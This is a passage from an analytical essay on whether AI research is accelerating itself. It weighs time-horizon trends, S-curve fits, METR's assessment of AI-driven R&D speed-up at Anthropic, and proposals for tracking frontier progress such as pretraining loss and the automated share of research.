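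A single impressive model is even weaker evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates what would happen if the jump to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 meant that the time horizon was now doubling every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven more doublings would take the horizon to 11,136 hours by the end of the year, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay calls this scenario unlikely. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, equivalent to about five months of progress. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above it. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not extend the frontier, this drop is weak evidence of where the frontier was heading, even though it could look like the end of a spike.

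### Has progress passed the middle of an S-curve?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the same time horizons fit a curve that levels off. The paper fits an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025.

The S-curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the most weight to the newest models with the longest horizons. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues also had too few models to set some aside for testing predictions.

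Later data contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve can't double after its inflection point, because it has already reached at least half of its total height. In METR's revised tests, the horizon was about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. Individual horizons are imprecise, but a curve past its midpoint would not produce a 2.4-fold rise in three months.

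Ge and colleagues also propose a version that is harder to refute, in which capability is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. In this version, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of a series of such S-curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and levels off after the last. An exponential trend would then depend on further breakthroughs, and fitting past data cannot guarantee that those will come.

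The measurements from February 2026 cannot test this version, because reasoning would still have been in its fast phase. Evidence from after June suggests there was no general slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that progress remained rapid but was becoming harder to measure. Ord notes that the longest tasks in METR's time-horizon test take humans about 16 hours, and that METR does not use that version of the test to estimate longer horizons. If measured horizons levelled off near 16 hours, the cause could be a shortage of long tasks in the test.

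Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and did not set out to prove that progress would stop. They say that data alone cannot rule out either possibility. Their fit is still a useful warning about inflection points, because it placed one in the past, and the horizon more than doubled soon after the fit was made.

### Measurements inside a laboratory

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

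Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thinks the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the earlier period falls after the bend of April 2024, so this appears to be a further acceleration rather than the same one measured again.

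METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors were also important in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

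If AI assistance makes researchers twice as fast and then stops improving their speed, progress follows the same curve twice as fast. That would not be a runaway as defined here, but it could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

Estimating the loop gain takes at least two measurements, about one generation apart. If AI adds 50% to the normal pace of research in one generation and 60% in the next, its contribution has grown by a factor of 1.2. That suggests a gain above one, provided that growth in staff or computing power did not cause the increase. METR's interval for the total increase in pace runs from 50% to 180%, a more than threefold range. If both measurements were that uncertain, a 20% change would be undetectable.

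The same uncertainty makes fixed thresholds hard to apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in a public report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

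Developers are also discussing which quantities they should jointly track. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's loss curve and explains why loss is not enough.

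The main problem with pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure anything that models learn from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, lists Kaplan's examples. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on the index (137 against 149). An alarm based on loss would have missed much of the acceleration that came with reasoning models. Developers can also shift the loss figure by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Kaplan favours using several measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research.

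Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, according to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals. With the full list, Tadepalli could have measured the automated share of research directly instead of inferring it from time horizons. None of the three proposed measurements is the generation time, although Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report it.

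Even if AI performed a rising share of AI research, that would not show that the research was speeding itself up. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing improvements. A more direct test would give successive models the same starting system and computing budget, with no human help, and compare how much each improves the system. The starting system would need plenty of room for improvement, or the later models would reach its limit and the test would understate how much better they had become at improving it.
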